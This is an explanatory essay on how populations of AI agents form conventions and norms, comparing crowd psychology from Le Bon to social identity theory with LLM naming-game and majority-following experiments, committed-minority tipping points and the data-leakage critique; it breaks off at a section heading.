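# How groups of AI agents behave: norms, suggestibility and whether they last as collective actors

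## AI agents, group norms and what psychology says about human crowds

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a computer carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next command. This lets an agent search the web, edit a file or send a message, and another agent that receives the message may act on it and reply. When hundreds of agents share a channel, these exchanges can produce group behaviour. For example, the agents may develop rules that nobody put in their instructions, or some may drop a correct answer because the others gave a different one. Researchers have looked for such behaviour in laboratory games, on a social network, in simulated towns, and on a message board that about 1,200 of OpenAI's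 test agents used in July 2026.

Psychologists' findings about human crowds are a more useful guide to groups of AI agents than the theory behind words like "herd", "mob" and "contagion". That theory dates from the 1890s and holds that people in a crowd lose their judgement. The psychologists who tested it reached a rather different conclusion. However, a group of agents also differs from any human crowd in some basic respects.

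### Agents, instances and runs

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed during training. A company can load the same weights many times, and each running copy is an instance. A run is one instance's work on one task, from launch until it finishes, someone stops it, or it uses up its time or computing budget. The instance sees only its context: its instructions, the messages and command results received so far, and whatever it has written. When the run ends, the context is lost, except for any parts saved elsewhere.

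When a norm is stored outside the agent instances, it is often in a shared record, such as a message board, file or log that several agents can read and write. Suppose an agent discovers that a test server crashes whenever two agents use it at once, and posts a request on the board to reserve the server first. Its run ends an hour later. The next morning another instance, with no memory of the first, reads the board and reserves the server. The rule is still followed even though the only agent that saw the crash is no longer running.

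People in a crowd have different upbringings, whereas instances of one model share the same weights and differ only in their contexts and in the randomness with which a model usually picks its words. Instances with different roles or histories in their contexts can still behave quite differently, and many groups mix models from several companies. But instances of one model may agree without any influence, so anyone who wants to show that agents swayed one another needs a comparison with instances that worked alone. When a thousand strangers independently give the same answer to a hard question, their agreement is fairly good evidence for it, but a thousand instances may all have made the same mistake.

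Someone who goes to a demonstration remembers it and may turn up at the next one with the same friends, whereas an AI instance keeps nothing after its run ends. An operator can also stop half the members of a group, copy the other half, or swap in a newer model overnight, which no organiser of a human crowd can do. Agents influence each other almost entirely through text, without shoving, shouting or facial expressions.

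### Conventions and norms

A convention is a regularity that members of a group follow because they expect the others to follow it. For example, when a phone call drops, both people might ring back and get an engaged tone, or both might wait. In many groups, the person who made the call rings back and the other waits, because each expects this of the other. If the wrong person rings back, there is a moment's confusion but nobody is offended.

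A norm, unlike a mere convention, is a regularity that members of a group also treat as binding, so they criticise or punish anyone who breaks it. Queueing at a bakery is a norm. If a customer walks straight to the counter, people in the queue will object, including some who are in no hurry. The practical way to tell a norm from a convention is to see how others react when somebody breaks the pattern. A convention can become a norm over time, and many patterns are somewhere in between.

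With AI agents, a regularity may also be neither a convention nor a norm. If every instance of a model signs its messages with the same phrase, the habit may come straight from training and would then appear just as reliably in an instance that had never met another. Calling the phrase a convention requires some evidence that agents use it because others do, such as switching when the others switch, while calling it a norm requires some evidence that they object when one of them leaves it out.

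### The crowd as a loss of judgement

The French writer Gustave Le Bon published *The Crowd* in 1895, thinking largely of the French Revolution. He thought that people become a crowd when their feelings and ideas turn in a single direction and their separate personalities fade, and that a "collective mind" then takes over. A thousand people who happen to stand in the same square are not a crowd in his sense unless this happens. He allowed that thousands of isolated people could become a psychological crowd under the force of a great national event, and that half a dozen people could be enough to form one.

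Le Bon gave three causes for the way crowds behave. The first is that being in a large group makes people feel invincible, and its anonymity removes their sense of responsibility. The second is contagion, in which feelings and acts spread until people sacrifice their own interests. The third is suggestibility, which produces the contagion and which he considered by far the most important cause. He thought a person in a crowd obeys suggestions as a hypnotised subject obeys the hypnotist. He concluded that a crowd is always less intelligent than its members, though it may be morally better or worse than they are. He cited the peaceable members of the revolutionary Convention who voted to guillotine innocent people, and the nobles who voted away their own privileges on the night of 4 August 1789, which he was sure none of them would have done alone.

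The sociologist Gabriel Tarde had already described how behavior spreads by imitation. As a magistrate, he had noticed how large a part imitation plays in crime, and in *The Laws of Imitation* (1890) he extended the observation to language, law, art and institutions. He thought imitation was basic to everyday social life, not just to riots, although he too compared it to sleepwalking. He separated custom, in which people copy their ancestors, from fashion, in which they copy their contemporaries. This distinction is useful for describing AI agents. An instance that copies a message posted a minute ago is following a fashion, while one that follows an old log entry written by instances that no longer exist is following something closer to a custom.

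Sigmund Freud largely accepted Le Bon's description but thought that "suggestion" named the phenomenon without explaining it. In *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego* (1921) he started from two lasting, organised groups, the Catholic Church and the army. He argued that emotional attachment holds them together. Each member loves the same leader and believes that the leader loves all members equally. Members identify with one another because each has put the leader in the place of their own ideal. Freud's best argument came from panic. An army that has faced great danger calmly may collapse under a lesser one, which suggests that the danger did not cause the collapse. He thought that the soldiers' tie to their leader had broken, and that this had broken their ties to one another. He also allowed that an idea, or hatred of some person or institution, could take the leader's place.

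Freud's account tries to explain why some groups last. Le Bon hardly attempted this, and the crowds he described form and dissolve within hours. But Freud's evidence is thin. He argued from a religious thriller, a stage parody and the general reputation of armies, and it is hard to say what observation would have counted against his theory.

### Were they like that already?

In *Social Psychology* (1924), Floyd Allport rejected the idea of a collective mind. He argued that individual citizens stormed the Bastille, and that they had hated the old order for years before they met in the street. In his view, a common grievance draws people together and prepares each of them for the same act. He wrote that the individual in a crowd behaves "just as he would behave alone, only more so".

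Allport illustrated the mechanism behind the "more so" with an accident. He was pulling a small boy and girl in a cart when it tipped over. The boy, bruised and frightened, held back his tears until the girl began to wail, and then he cried too. Allport's explanation was that the fall had already made the boy ready to cry and the girl's crying released his tears, whereas a contagion theorist would say her crying caused his. The same thing happens in crowds on a larger scale. Seeing and hearing others act releases an act that each person is already set to perform. Their reactions then stimulate those who acted first, and the excitement builds.

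If a crowd's direction comes from its members, a leader can push it further along its course but can't turn it round, and a speaker who tries will be jeered or watch the crowd break up. This prediction is awkward for Le Bon. Allport knew of apparent exceptions, such as a young man who went to a meeting of radicals feeling hostile and found himself rising with the others for their hymn. Allport attributed this to a general submissiveness before large numbers, which comes close to bringing suggestibility back into the explanation. Decades later he granted that rejecting the idea of a crowd mind still left crowd-like behaviour to explain.

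Allport's account is the obvious first explanation to consider for instances of a single model, because they are far more alike before they meet than the members of any human crowd. When many of them suddenly behave identically, each may be responding as it would have alone. The account is less able to explain outcomes that depend on what happened between the members, such as two groups of identical instances ending up with different rules.

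### Deindividuation and the trouble with it

In 1952, Leon Festinger and two colleagues tested Le Bon's idea in the laboratory under the name deindividuation. The theory holds that people submerged in a group stop seeing themselves as individuals, and their inner restraints weaken. The researchers had groups of students at the University of Michigan discuss resentment towards their parents. In the groups that voiced more hostility, members were also worse at recalling who had said what. That fitted the theory, though a heated discussion might by itself make it harder to remember who spoke.

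Philip Zimbardo developed the idea into a fuller model in 1969, with anonymity as one of the main triggers. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, a review by Huang and Li (2016), shows that later experiments had conflicting results. Zimbardo's female students gave longer fake electric shocks when they wore hoods and oversized coats than when they wore their own clothes and name tags. When he repeated the study with soldiers, the identifiable men in uniform gave the longer shocks. In 1979, Robert Johnson and Leslie Downing dressed some participants as nurses and others in robes like those of the Ku Klux Klan, and the "nurses" gave fewer shocks. The costume should have made no difference if anonymity only removed restraint. Participants seemed to take a cue from it about how someone dressed that way behaves.

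In the meta-analysis *Deindividuation and antinormative behavior*, Postmes and Spears (1998) pooled the results of 60 earlier studies. They found little support for the claim that anonymity and large groups make people break social norms, and none for the loss of self-awareness that was supposed to cause this. Instead, anonymous group members conformed more closely to the norms of the particular situation. The sociologists David Schweingruber and Ronald Wohlstein also looked for research showing that crowds are especially suggestible and found none, according to PsyBlog's *Crowd Psychology* (2022).

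Crowds follow rules, even ones that outsiders find appalling, so the open question became where those rules come from.

### Norms that emerge, and norms that come with an identity

In *Collective Behavior* (1957), the American sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian argued that crowds tend to form when something unusual has happened and ordinary rules give no clear guidance. People mill about, exchange rumours and ask one another what is going on. A few suggest an explanation or simply act, and others watch to see how people react. Gradually one way of behaving comes to seem proper. Turner and Killian called this an emergent norm, and they stressed that it does not require everyone to feel the same. In any crowd some people are committed, some are curious and some hope to steal something. Many go along or keep quiet because they sense that the crowd would disapprove if they objected,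 and their silence makes the crowd look more unanimous than it is.

Solomon Asch's experiments of the same decade, in which people gave plainly wrong answers after hearing others do so, had shown how strong that kind of pressure can be. Emergent norm theory also suits agents on a message board fairly well, since their milling is in writing and one can often find the post that first proposed the rule. The theory is weaker at explaining how a crowd can change course in seconds, because talking takes time. It also explains little about why a group adopts one stranger's proposal and ignores another's.

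The social identity account addresses that gap. It grew out of work by Henri Tajfel and John Turner, including experiments in which people favoured members of their own group even when the grouping was trivial. On this account, people have a personal identity and many social ones (student, Catholic, supporter of a football club), each with its own norms, and which one is uppermost depends on the circumstances. Le Bon thought people in crowds lose their identity and, with it, all standards. Social Science Space's *Crowds and COVID* contrasts this with the social identity view that people in crowds shift from a personal to a social identity, and their standards shift too.

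Stephen Reicher's evidence came from a riot in St Pauls, a poor and racially mixed district of Bristol. On 2 April 1980 police raided the Black and White Café there. A crowd fought them, stoned and burned police cars, and drove the police out of the district for several hours. Reicher reconstructed the events from interviews, official and press reports and photographs for a study published in 1984. In the phase he analysed, before the looting began, people attacked the police and their vehicles but left homes and passers-by alone. When someone threw stones at the police, others joined in, but when someone broke a bus window, others disapproved and nobody joined in. The crowd chased the police to the edge of St Pauls and stopped there, and some of the people who had been fighting then directed traffic.

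Contagion does not easily explain those limits, because it should have spread the attack on the bus as readily as the attack on the police cars. The limits make sense if people were acting as members of the St Pauls community against a force they saw as an intruder. Participants described themselves that way, and The Open University's *Social identities and the dynamics of crowds* adds that being from St Pauls meant, for some, oppression by the police, exploitation by financial institutions and poverty in a rich society. It also lists financial institutions and symbols of luxury among the targets, which covers more of the disturbance than Reicher's 1984 analysis did. The participants were also not anonymous to each other, since many were neighbours.

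A shared idea of "our area" explains why people stopped at the boundary of the district. It also explains how they acted together so quickly. They didn't have to negotiate a rule, because each person could look at what others were doing, judge whether it was the sort of thing St Pauls people would do that day, and act on that judgment. Allport would have said that each resident already resented the police and the raid released that resentment. A single case study built on recollections can't fully rule that out, but private resentment, even added up across residents, gives no obvious reason to stop at the district's boundary.

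Later researchers extended the account to crowds whose norms change during an event. *The evolving normative dimensions of “riot”* develops the "elaborated" model, in which members' shared view of who they are defines both what is proper and what is possible. That view depends on context, much of which is how the other side behaves. For example, police who treat a mixed crowd as one hostile mass can give its members a reason to see themselves as one group.

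### Anonymous groups that talk by text

One branch of the social identity account is especially relevant to AI agents because psychologists developed it for people typing to each other on computers. Early researchers of email and online discussion had found insults and extreme decisions, and explained them in Le Bon's manner, as a loss of restraint when people cannot see or hear each other. *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online* (Spears and Postmes, 2013) describes the alternative, the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), which rejects deindividuation theory despite its name. According to SIDE, if people think of themselves as members of a group and cannot see what makes the other members individuals, the group becomes more prominent in their minds and they follow its norms more closely.

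The model distinguishes two effects of anonymity. When members can't tell each other apart as individuals, the group identity gets stronger. Being anonymous to outsiders also lets members do things that the group approves of but the outsiders would punish. Both effects apply to a hooded crowd facing the police. Only the first applies to a set of agents that know each other only by number, under an operator who reads every message.

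In the first computer experiment, in 1990, Russell Spears and colleagues had psychology students discuss issues by text, either in separate rooms or facing one another. They told some that the study concerned psychology students as a group and others that it concerned individual personalities, and they showed everyone what psychology students typically thought. Students moved furthest towards the group norm when they sat alone and thought of themselves as psychology students, while those who sat alone and thought of themselves as individuals moved away from it. Isolation therefore strengthened the effect of whichever identity the students had in mind.

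In the first of two later studies, a word puzzle subtly primed groups to think about either efficiency or patient care before they discussed a hospital's problems. Anonymous groups followed the primed norm more than groups whose members saw each other's portraits. In the second study, the researchers primed only two members of each group of four with efficiency, and the other two adopted the norm, again mainly when the group was anonymous. In related work, Eun-Ju Lee found that people who could not identify one another paid less attention to the quality of an argument and more to what most of the group thought.

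Huang and Li pooled 13 articles on online groups and found that anonymity had a small average effect on conformity (0.16). The effect was medium (0.33) where members could not see each other. The evidence on physical separation and on withholding personal details was too weak to support a conclusion. The effect was larger where members were aware of a rival group (0.22 against 0.10). One study they discuss found that anonymity reduced adherence to group norms where members had built the group's identity from their own contributions, and increased it only where the identity came ready-made.

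Agents on a shared board look much like the participants in the high-conformity condition. They meet through text, have no faces, often carry interchangeable names, and may have a group label in their instructions. This resemblance is only a reason to look for strong conformity among them. In the psychological model, people conform because the way they see themselves shifts, and nobody has shown that a language model has a self-image that could shift in this way. A language model might also follow the majority because human text contains many examples of people doing so, or because the most frequent answer in its context is the easiest to continue.

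Reicher, Spears and colleagues (2016) argue in *Disputing deindividuation* that the remedy for bad group behaviour is to change the group's norms, and that trying to turn members back into individuals doesn't address the cause. If agents resemble people in this respect, giving each one a distinctive name would help less than correcting what is presented as normal in their shared record.

### What to ask about a group of agents

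For AI agents, the old dispute between Le Bon and Allport becomes a fairly concrete question about how the group's norms formed. A norm may come from the operator's instructions, from habits that all instances share through their weights, or from something one agent did that others adopted. Only the last is a group process in the sense that interested Turner and Killian. To establish it, one needs to know what the agents would have done alone, and whether they treated the pattern as binding or merely followed it.

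Le Bon would expect agents to follow almost any of one another's suggestions, while the St Pauls study suggests they would be selective, taking up some proposals and ignoring others. Failed proposals are therefore as informative as successful ones, though people who write up striking cases tend to leave them out. It also matters whether an agent changed course because of an argument, because of the number of others who had already done so, or because of who was asking.

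The hardest question is what remains of a group after it disperses. The crowd at St Pauls went home, but the community it had acted for was still there the next morning and remembered what had happened. A group of agents may lose every member in an afternoon and leave behind only a file. New instances that read the file might be continuing the old group or starting another with the same rules. Which it is bears on whether the group was ever an actor in its own right, a question philosophers of group agency have debated for human organisations. Researchers can at least check whether the new instances kept the rules and still enforced them, and whether anything survived once the file was gone.

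## How agents settle on a shared convention: the naming game experiments

The naming game is a simple model of how a group can agree on a shared word with nobody in charge. The computer scientist Luc Steels introduced it in 1995, and *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical rules. Each player keeps a list of words for the same object, and all the lists start empty. At each step, a speaker and a listener are chosen at random. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both players delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. The lists grow at first, then pairs of players begin to agree, and finally the whole group settles fairly suddenly on one name.

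Simple computer programs reliably settle on a shared convention, and in 2015 Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli showed that people do too, even when no participant can see the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play the naming game. The names in their game are arbitrary and the instructions favour none of them, so it is a good test of whether agents can produce a convention by interacting.

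### The set-up

A standard run has 24 instances of one model. In each round, the program picks two at random and gives each a prompt with the rules, a list of ten letters to use as names, and a record of its own last five interactions (what it chose, what its partner chose and how many points it got). The two choose a letter at the same time. If they choose the same one, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. The program shuffles the list for each player every time, so that agents can't agree just by taking the first letter.

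The instructions describe a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" in which the goal is to get as many points as possible for Player 1. They don't mention a wider population, and nothing rewards agreement across it.

An agent scores best on average by choosing the name its partners are most likely to use. If a partner will use a given name with probability *b*, choosing that name earns an average of 100*b* − 50(1 − *b*) points. With ten names and no history, *b* is one in ten and an agent loses 35 points on average. Other experiments measure a pull towards the most common choice, called "majority force", but here the scoring alone would give an agent reason to make that choice.

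The team ran the game with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Five interactions by hand

Suppose four agents are choosing between two names, M and Q. Each agent picks the name its partners have used most often in the interactions it can remember. If there is a tie, it picks the one it saw most recently. Real models don't follow this rule exactly, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, found that a rule of this kind, which game theorists call fictitious play, describes the choices of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash well.

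| Interaction | Pair | Names chosen | Next choice of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | M, Q | Q, M, none yet, none yet |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | M, M | Q, M, M, M |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Q, M | M, M, Q, M |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | M, M | M, M, Q, M |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | Q, M | M, M, M, M |

In the first interaction, agents 1 and 2 guess different names, and each switches to the name the other used. Agents 3 and 4 then both guess M. When agent 3 later meets a partner who plays Q, it has seen M and Q once each, so it switches to Q, the more recent name. Agent 4 meets a partner who plays Q in the last interaction but keeps M because two earlier partners had used it. After that, every agent will choose M, so every pair will match.

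If agents 3 and 4 had both guessed Q in the second interaction, the same five pairings would have ended with all four agents using Q. The result depends on one chance match, which later interactions spread to the other agents.

Agents need memory to settle on a shared name. If they remembered only their last interaction and always copied their partner after a failure, two agents who disagreed would swap names, and the number of agents using each name would never change.

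### How fast they agreed

Each model's population settled on a single name. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by population round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. The team's later papers define a population round as as many interactions as there are agents. If the same definition applies here, 15 rounds is about 360 interactions, or 30 per agent. Several names were about equally popular for a while, then one became dominant and quickly replaced the rest.

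With Llama 3, Ashery and colleagues also tried up to 200 agents and all 26 letters of the alphabet. The populations still agreed, and the larger ones needed about as many rounds as the smaller ones.

### A preference that single agents do not show

Some names won more often than others, though equally good names should win about equally often. Some of this imbalance came from the agents' individual preferences. Given the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents with no history overwhelmingly chose A, and their populations always settled on A. An observer who saw only the final agreement might have credited the group with a choice its members would have made alone.

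Groups sometimes favored one letter even when single agents had no detectable preference. The team offered just Q and M and asked each model thousands of times for a first choice, with an empty memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose M 5,016 times and Q 4,984 times, and the other models were also statistically neutral. Yet when groups played the game, M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. The evidence that groups favor M is overwhelming for the Llama models. It is weak for Claude on this pair of letters, because fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve.

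Ashery and colleagues traced the effect in Llama 3.1 by testing how agents responded to particular histories. After one successful match an agent nearly always kept its name, and after one failure it nearly always switched. M and Q first differed in the third interaction. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Even a small bias like this means that agents meet M more often, succeed with it more often, and so use it still more.

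The team calls this "collective bias" and stresses that tests of isolated agents miss it. Tests with an empty memory do miss it, but the tilt is a disposition of the single model that appears once the model receives the right history. A researcher could therefore find it by writing invented histories into the context of one instance. This result fits Floyd Allport's view that crowds release what their members are already set to do. Interaction adds the histories and the feedback that turns a modest tilt into a unanimous outcome.

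### How many holdouts it takes to change the name

A committed minority is a subgroup whose members never change their choice, whatever the others do. In 2018 Centola, Baronchelli and colleagues tested such minorities in groups of people who had already settled on a name. The finding is usually summarized as a minority of about 25% being able to overturn a convention. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, puts the observed transition between 21% and 25% of the group.

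Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one name, then added committed agents, which always played the other name. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions were matches again. The number of committed agents needed to overturn it depended heavily on the model and on whether the group started from the name it tended to favour (the "strong" one) or the other (the "weak" one).

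| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn the strong name | Needed to overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 population drifted from Q to M without any committed agents, while Llama 2 needed 67% of agents to be committed, which is no longer a minority. Claude's threshold is close to the human figure of about 25%, but the four models' thresholds range from zero to two thirds, so one result near 25% is weak evidence that the models match humans. The samples are also small, with ten runs per condition and three for Llama 3, which had a shorter memory in this test.

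A fairly small minority can change the convention because the agents it wins over help to win over others. Suppose agents follow the simple rule from the four-agent example and have a full memory of five. If 10% of the population is committed to the new name, fewer than 1% of the other agents will at any moment have met it in at least three of their last five interactions. If 25% is committed, about 10% will have. Those agents then start to use the new name, so the rest meet it more often.

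Committed agents win only by causing failed matches until the others adjust. They offer no arguments and have no special standing. The agents that switch are suggestible in the broad sense of being moved by what others do, but not in the hypnotic sense Le Bon had in mind, because they are following their scores. The experiment gives good evidence that the shared name is a convention and not just a habit from training, because agents drop it when enough of the others do. It does not show that the name is a norm, because an agent that uses the wrong letter makes its partner lose 50 points, but the partner has no way to object or to punish that agent in particular.

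### Group size and basins of attraction

In October 2025 the team followed up with *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), on how the outcome depends on the number of agents. The journal PNAS published it in August 2026. The team replaced the letters with pairs of words that can carry social bias, such as "man" and "woman", and used four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4.

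Running a language model for every move of thousands of agents would cost too much. An agent with two words to choose from and a memory of five interactions has only 1,365 possible memory states, so the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing either word in every state. They then simulated agents that drew their choices from this table, and checked that small simulated populations behaved like those using the real model.

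In groups of 24, single-agent preferences fared in one of three ways:

- **Amplified.** Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" produced populations that agreed on "Mexican" more often than the lean would suggest.
- **Created.** Agents neutral between "White" and "African" produced populations that favoured "African".
- **Reversed.** Agents that leaned towards "straight" over "gay" produced populations that settled on "gay".

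Models with nearly the same individual tendencies could also settle on different conventions as populations. When the options were "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi-4 converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 converged on "his".

The agents are only trying to match each other, so these results don't mean that a population has acquired an opinion about Mexicans or gay people. City St George's, the London university where Flint and Baronchelli work, similarly describes the bias as a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values.

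Larger populations were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest population shown to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the number of agents grew. Above a threshold size, populations that could agree always agreed on the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Llama 3.1's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six agents or more.

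To explain this, Flint and colleagues describe a population by the share of its agents in each memory state. Let $s_k$ be the share in state $k$, and let $T(i,j \to k)$ be the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after playing one in state $j$. In a very large population luck averages out, and the share in state $k$ changes at the rate

$$\sum_{i,j} T(i,j \to k)\, s_i\, s_j \; - \; s_k$$

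The sum represents agents entering state $k$, and the subtracted $s_k$ represents agents leaving it. The population stops changing when the two are equal for every state, as they are when all agents agree on either word. A word's basin of attraction is the set of starting mixtures from which the population reaches agreement on that word.

All agents begin with empty memories, so every run starts from the same state. From there, a large population follows the same path and settles on the same word each time. In a small population, a few chance matches early on can lead the group to settle on the other word instead.

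Often agreement on either word is stable, so a group already settled on the weak word would keep it, even though a large group starting afresh would never reach that agreement. In other cases agreement on the weak word is unstable, and a group that starts there soon abandons it. For two word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", large populations of Llama 3.1 never agreed.

The philosophical paper *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) concludes from these results that whether such a convention counts as a norm may depend on population size. It uses "norm" to cover more than rules whose breach draws criticism, but the worry is reasonable. If a thousand agents can only ever arrive at one word, it is doubtful that they settled on it from among alternatives.

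### When agents can meet only some of the others

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same four probability tables to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks where each agent could meet only its neighbours.

Agents took up to twelve times as long to agree on sparse networks, and occasionally a different convention won. With GPT-4o's table, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs when 1,000 agents mixed freely. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs. With 100,000 agents in the same arrangement, it won every run.

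The position of committed agents mattered even more than their number. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were at the edge of the network. This makes a single tipping point for AI agents look even less plausible. It also means that a few committed agents in well-connected positions could shift a convention that looked secure in a test where all agents mixed freely.

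### Do the models already know the game?

Within days of the first paper, the social scientists Barrie and Törnberg (2025) pointed out in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data. The agents might therefore be recognising a familiar experiment and reproducing its known result.

To test this, they gave 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times what the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one action. GPT-4.1 described the basic structure correctly in the answer that the critics print, but did not identify it as the naming game.

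In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer the criticism with evidence about how the models interpreted the game. They asked several models whether they faced one player or a whole population, and every response said one player. With a single partner, it makes sense to lock in the first name that works, but in a population different pairs would lock in different names and the group would never agree. They add that a memorised ending cannot easily explain why committed minorities overturn a settled name, or why Llama 3.1 abandons one without any push.

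I think the reply succeeds against the idea that agents recite a known outcome, since no textbook says that M should beat Q.

It is less effective against a milder version of the objection, that the agents' habits of repeating a success and copying after a failure come from training. Those habits very likely do come from training. But people also bring such habits to a laboratory, and Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention evidence that economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than others.

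Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the program made agents keep only the last matched name after a success, which would make further matches trivial. The reply defends this as a standard part of the naming game. The group-size study is more reassuring on this point because its equations contain no such rule. Agents drop only the oldest entry when their memory is full, and nearly all populations still converged. An experiment with group labels, described later, includes a counter-norm test that bears on the same dispute.

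### Newer tests, but not with the newest models

Every model in the 2025 experiments is now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and Llama 2 from 2023. The 2026 studies add models that are hardly newer. The network study reused the tables from GPT-4o and other models of that period, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The broadest replication is by Bin Tareaf, who ran 12 open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Ten formed conventions. The result at first seemed to support the sceptics. Six models agreed as early as the test could detect, and in the five whose records survived, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions without having influenced one another, always by choosing the first name in the list.

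In this experiment, though, all agents had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. They still ended on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the label itself, but they now needed some negotiation to reach it. A seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs. For these small models, a convention came partly from the models' weights and partly from interaction.

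Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that Gemini 2.0 Flash had no significant preference among their ten letters in 2,000 first choices made without any history. They then placed 16 agents on networks where each agent had three neighbours. In the more centralised networks, groups often got stuck with several local conventions, and a longer memory made them settle into that division sooner. Agents with no shared favourite can evidently coordinate with their neighbours without agreeing as a group.

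Tipping points varied as much as before. Bin Tareaf could estimate one for seven models, of which two tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more. In two other models, even 40% was not enough. The two that tipped at 20% are close to the human range, especially since the study tested only certain shares, but the models as a group are not. How the frontier models of late 2026 would play is still unknown.

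These experiments also leave open what would happen if members were replaced. A newcomer with an empty memory would probably pick up the established name after a failure or two, since nearly all its partners would be using it. If the whole population were replaced at once, the convention would be lost, because it existed only in the agents' memories. Yet a large enough population of the same model might well arrive at the same word again, so finding that word in use later would not by itself show that the old group had passed anything on.

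## How many agents can agree: the majority-following experiments

Agents in the naming game earned points for matching their partners. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave their agents no points and no instruction to agree. The agents chose between two meaningless options, saw what all the others had chosen, and chose again. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, nearly two years after the first preprint.

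### The set-up

Half of the agents start with each opinion. The program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The answer replaces the agent's old opinion, and the program picks again. One unit of time contains as many picks as there are agents, so each agent answers once per unit on average.

An agent has no memory of earlier turns, and the list leaves out its own current choice, so it can't knowingly keep or change an opinion. When the options were "yes" and "no", models strongly preferred "yes". The team therefore used the letters k and z, and swapped them at random between steps to cancel any remaining preference. The prompt is not quite neutral, because it calls the other agents "your friends". The most capable models behaved much the same under most other wordings, but two of the five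 wordings gave a very different pattern with Llama 3 70B.

The team tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In groups of 50, with 20 runs of ten time units each, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents reached unanimity in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. Llama 3 70B agents moved towards agreement but did not reach it within the ten time units.

### The majority force

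Let *m* be the first option's lead, meaning the number of agents supporting it minus the number supporting the other, divided by the size of the group. If 60 agents out of 100 support the first option, *m* is 0.2. The team measured how often an agent picked the first option at each value of *m*, and found that the probability approximately follows

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

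The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, passing through zero. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the more common choice. At β = 0 the agent picks either option with equal probability, and at a very large β it joins the majority however small the lead.

If every agent chose again with this probability, the new lead would on average be 2*P* − 1, which equals tanh(β*m*). With β = 1.5, a lead of 0.2 grows to tanh(0.3), or about 0.29, then to 0.41 and 0.55. With β = 0.8, the same lead shrinks to about 0.16, then to 0.13 and 0.10. For small leads, tanh(β*m*) is almost exactly β*m*, so a small lead grows when β is above 1 and shrinks when β is below 1. In the experiment agents answer one at a time, so the lead moves in smaller steps but in the same direction.

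This formula also appears in the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, where each atom has a "spin" that points up or down, and all the other spins pull on it equally. Heat makes the spins flip at random. When the magnet is hot, about half point each way, and below a critical temperature most of them line up. The formula above gives the probability that a spin points up, with β as the inverse of the temperature. Researchers can therefore reuse a century of results about magnets, but the match doesn't mean that agents and atoms line up for the same reason.

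In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that every model the team tested follows this law. The April 2025 version of the paper reports an exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go slightly against small majorities.

### From a majority to unanimity

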